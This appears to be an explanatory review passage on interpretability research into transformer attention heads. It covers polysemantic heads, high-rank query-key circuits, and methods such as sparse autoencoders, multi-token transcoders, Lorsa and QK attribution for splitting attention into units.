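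One head performs induction on rhymes. In a poem with a line ending in "dream", it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The most important query-side feature represents an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the most important key-side feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as in an ordinary induction head, but the head matches similar sounds instead of identical tokens. Other induction heads match words across languages, opposites, or items in the same place in two lists. A score that requires identical tokens will underrate all of these heads. The rhyme explanation comes from feature attributions on one example, and Luger and colleagues did not report a controlled test with new rhymes.

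A second head was already known to measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also joins words that the tokenizer has split, such as "interpret" and "ability", and split years, such as "1" and "776". To check whether these behaviours are separate, Luger and colleagues collected the token pairs with the largest outputs and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs.

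They treat this analysis as a source of hypotheses, because a large difference between activations may not affect attention. In the case of years, the attributions suggested a rule linking "1" to any three-digit ending. But when they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They do not explain why it stops there. They also have not tried a more direct test of polysemanticity, which would be to build three heads that each perform one behaviour and check that the three together reproduce the original head.

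The third head selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, much like the "correct letter" heads in Chinchilla, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. In a dialogue or a sentiment-classification task, it also finds and copies content that the model has marked as relevant. The features differ completely between these cases, and principal component analysis showed one continuous cloud instead of clusters.

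Luger and colleagues therefore looked at what the head's key matrix does to the "correct answer" feature. Features for other kinds of relevant content point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them close to "correct answer". When they repeated this for a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general job, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on every text.

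The fourth head is the least well understood. It mostly attends between places and people, and custom sentences suggested that it attends to the item that does not belong. Luger and colleagues tested this with 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. The figure would be about 20% for a head with no preference.

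The weights show how this happens. After subtracting averages, the researchers compared the vectors for countries and cities by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average similarity of 0.17. The head's query and key matrices change this to −0.47, while a country's similarity to cities in other countries stays near zero.

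On ordinary text the pattern is harder to find. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently meaningless "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median attention was 0.27. Attention from one place to another can thus pass through a token that names neither, and displaying the tokens would not show why. Many of the head's other examples do not fit the rule, and some are not about places.

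None of these experiments removed a head, so they don't establish how much the model relies on any of the four.

### Several jobs without superposition

The line-width head illustrates a difference between heads and MLP neurons. A neuron's output is a single number $a$ multiplied by a fixed vector $w$. If a neuron has an activation of 3 both for academic citations and for Korean text, it writes $3w$ in both cases. Later layers can only distinguish the two by using other neurons that respond differently. A model that keeps a polysemantic neuron's meanings apart therefore always represents each one by a combination of neurons, which is superposition.

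One head can do two jobs without help from any other head, because it can write in many directions in the residual stream. For example, it could write $3u_1$ when it joins a year and $3u_2$ when it joins a split word, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are different directions. A later component could then read $u_1$ to find years and ignore $u_2$. The two jobs still share a softmax, so they would compete for attention if both applied to the same token. This rarely matters in the line-width head, because a token is seldom both a line break and the end of a year.

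Polysemantic heads may also take part in superposition, and Luger and colleagues do not know whether the line-width head does. But finding that a head has several jobs is not in itself evidence that any of those jobs extends to other heads.

### What high rank means

Even a head with only one job may be hard to describe, because its circuits can have a high rank. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of simple parts needed to build it. A QK circuit of rank $R$ can be written as

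$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j = \sum_{r=1}^{R} (p_r \cdot x_i)(s_r \cdot x_j).$$

Each part multiplies the component along one direction $p_r$ at the current position by the component along one direction $s_r$ at the earlier position. With rank 1, a researcher has only one pair of directions to interpret. A typical head can have rank 64 or 128, and all the parts contribute to the same score.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a case that needs at least two parts. Claude 3.5 Haiku reads about "Aunt Mary Sue" and must later continue "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". In the relevant heads, a "Mary" feature on the query side matches a "token after Mary" feature on the key side, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle also match each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, are weak. A rank-one circuit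 could not produce this pattern because the product of its two cross terms must equal the product of its two matching terms, so the cross terms could not both be weak.

Luger and colleagues think that many natural units of attention might need only two to six parts, a number researchers have managed to interpret before. Others may need nearly as many parts as a whole head. The answer-selection head could be one of these, since it matches many kinds of relevant content by one general rule. Splitting it into simpler pieces might make each piece easier to read but hide the rule.

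### Learned units in place of heads

Researchers have tried several ways of dividing attention into smaller or more natural units.

| Method | What it learns or uses | Where the attention pattern comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on attention output | Directions in the combined output of a layer's heads | The original heads, which have already attended |
| Multi-token transcoder | Features to move, and a mixture of heads to move each one | A weighted combination of the original patterns |
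| Low-Rank Sparse Attention | Thousands of small heads | New QK circuits, which groups of small heads share |
| QK attribution | Pairs of features that raise or lower a head's score | The original head, whose score it breaks down |

A sparse autoencoder on attention output starts from the vector $o$ that all heads in a layer together write at one position. It learns

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, o + b), \qquad o \approx W_{\text{dec}}\, f,$$

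where ReLU sets negative values to zero and the training keeps most entries of $f$ at zero. Each remaining entry is a feature with one output direction. The vector $o$ is a sum over heads and earlier positions, so a researcher can calculate how much each contributed to a feature.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found these features broadly interpretable, including some for induction and succession. Adding them to graphs of how features influence each other helped, but less than the researchers had expected. Each head's contribution to a feature can change from prompt to prompt. The features also cannot explain why a head attended to a given token, because the method begins after attention has taken place.

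Multi-token transcoders tie each feature to a fixed mixture of heads. At each earlier position $j$, an encoder calculates the feature's activation $a_f(x_j)$. The feature then moves to position $i$ through a weighted combination of the original attention patterns, and a decoder writes it in direction $d_f$:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h c_{fh} A^h_{ij}\Big)\, a_f(x_j)$$

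The weights $c_{fh}$ measure how much feature $f$ uses head $h$, and they can be negative. A researcher can see where the information came from and where it went. Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads. The method still takes the attention patterns from the original model, so it doesn't explain how those patterns form.

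Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, replaces the whole attention layer. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained it to reproduce a layer's output from the layer's input. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads stand in for the 12 original heads of a layer, and only the 64 with the largest activations write at any position. In Llama-3.1-8B, there are about 32,000 in place of 32, with 128 active. Each Lorsa head reads one direction and writes one direction:

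$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h \in \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

The pattern $A^h$ comes from a new full-size QK circuit. In Pythia, 64 heads share each such circuit, and in Llama, 128 do. Keeping the original QK circuits instead raised the share of unexplained variance from 11.3% to 12.4%, so the new circuits learn something that the original ones lack, but the difference is small.

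He et al. recovered finer versions of induction, name-mover, successor and copy-suppression heads. On the prompt "36+62=" in Llama, three Lorsa heads identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

The researchers compared Lorsa heads with sparse autoencoder features by asking a language model to describe each from examples and then predict its behaviour on other texts. In 24 layer-by-layer comparisons, Lorsa scored higher in six and lower in three, with no clear difference in the other 15. Most of the learned heads were inactive. In early attempts, the researchers also failed to find Lorsa heads that work together across layers, as previous-token and induction heads do.

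### Why copying breaks into many pieces

Sparse autoencoders on attention output, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all limit each unit to one output direction. This suits a narrow behaviour, such as raising the logit of "mind" after "keep … in". It suits copying much less well. To copy whichever token it finds, an OV circuit needs approximately the form

$$W_O W_V \approx \sum_t u_t\, r_t^\top,$$

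where $r_t$ detects token $t$ and $u_t$ raises the logit of that token. A unit with one output direction can hold only one term of this sum. Copying "sat", "Mary" and "Potter" independently takes three units, although all three attend by the same rule. He and colleagues' induction heads split in this way. One copies only "you" and "your", while others handle last names, abbreviations or the fragment "ve".

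Jermyn and colleagues found that many induction features in multi-token transcoders used almost identical mixtures of heads, and that grouping features by these mixtures gave meaningful clusters. If attention contained two distinct kinds of behaviour, narrow ones and broad copying ones, the clusters should have come in two typical sizes. Instead, their sizes followed a smooth distribution, however many clusters the researchers chose. A group of features may be a better unit than a single feature, but this experiment does not show where to draw the boundaries between groups.

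Limiting the QK circuit to one pair of directions works even less well. Jermyn et al. could not find a set-up that rebuilt attention patterns from such pairs both accurately and sparsely. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features they allowed. Performance also dropped sharply when He et al. made Lorsa's QK circuits smaller than those of the original heads. Training difficulties could partly explain these failures, as Jermyn et al. acknowledge, but the failures are also consistent with the signs of high rank in the individual heads.

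A head may still have simple structure within it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space in which queries and keys meet into several interpretable low-rank parts. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) finds that singular vectors reliably line up with features in a model where the features can be observed directly, and explains theoretically when this should happen.

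### Keeping the head and explaining its score

QK attribution does not replace heads at all. Kamath and colleagues write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features from sparse autoencoders, plus an error term. If feature $f$ has direction $v_f$ and activation $a_f$, the main part of a head's score is

$$\sum_{f,g} a_f(x_i)\, a_g(x_j)\; v_f^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_g.$$

Sorting these terms by size shows which pairs of features made the score high or low. The rest of the score comes from bias and error terms. The method explains a score before the softmax, but the final attention also depends on the scores at every other position. A researcher can list those scores too, but has to work out by hand which of them matter.

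Kamath and colleagues tested the explanations by changing features inside the model, which the HeadVis case studies did not do. After a passage that mentions Aunt Sally, the heads that complete "Aunt" with "Sally" respond to a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed this feature in the keys of 3% to 10% of the heads, the model named other aunts. Suppressing it in fewer than half as many heads was enough when they kept the other heads' attention fixed, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

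In another case, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend when a colour and an object fit together, and others when they do not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Amplifying the output of just one of these heads could also change the answer. The same heads appeared to check sums such as 18+5=23. The head was a useful unit here, but its function became clear only through the features it compares.

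### Does one behaviour span several heads?

Toy models show that attention superposition is possible. Jermyn and others constructed one in 2024 in which two heads carried out five separate units of attention. But even in toy models, it can be unclear what counts as superposition. *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* describes an earlier model in which one head made a prediction and a second head cancelled it when it was wrong. Its developers thought this was closer to combining simple features into a complex one than to superposition, because each head had a clear task.

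In real language models, Jermyn and colleagues found that a transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy when each feature was restricted to one head. The restricted features were also harder to interpret and more often linked unrelated tokens. Similarly, an autoencoder trained on the heads' value vectors from two layers together needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained on the layers separately. The researchers asked readers to treat these results as preliminary.

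He et al. measured how many original heads each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M draws on, counting the fewest that together supply 90% of its output. In an appendix, they report that about half of the Lorsa heads draw on one original head, a quarter on two, and the rest on three or more. In the main text, however, they put the share that draws on several original heads at only about 25%.

Neither result distinguishes superposition from duplication. The Lorsa head that copies "you" draws about equally on two original heads, each of which researchers can recognise as an induction head on its own. A transcoder feature would also benefit from using both heads, even if no behaviour were hidden. Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. In May 2026 they still suspected that such behaviours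 exist, but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. Their paper is more cautious than the earlier one, and Jermyn co-authored both.

Rank-one pieces of weight matrices are a strong candidate for an alternative to the single head. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divided each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into such pieces, which can span all six heads in a layer. The training aimed for only a few pieces to be necessary on any input, with the others removable in any combination without much effect on the output. On average, 205 of about 10,000 active pieces were necessary at each position.

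In several layer 1 heads, the same query piece and key piece interact most strongly over short distances. Ablating this query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating other query pieces made no visible difference. The heads mostly read from different parts of the residual stream, so together they may carry more information about recent tokens than one head could.

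This is causal evidence that several heads share part of a mechanism. But the test measured attention, not the model's predictions, and the decomposition is imperfect. Randomly reducing the supposedly unnecessary pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after about 27% of its training compute. Deliberately chosen reductions did far more damage.

The example also does not meet Luger and colleagues' standard, because head 1 in this layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token and is therefore recognisable as a previous-token head on its own. Bushnaq and colleagues do not call the result superposition either. They reserve the term for a layer that spreads its computations across a smaller number of heads, and they worked out three behaviours in a layer of six heads.
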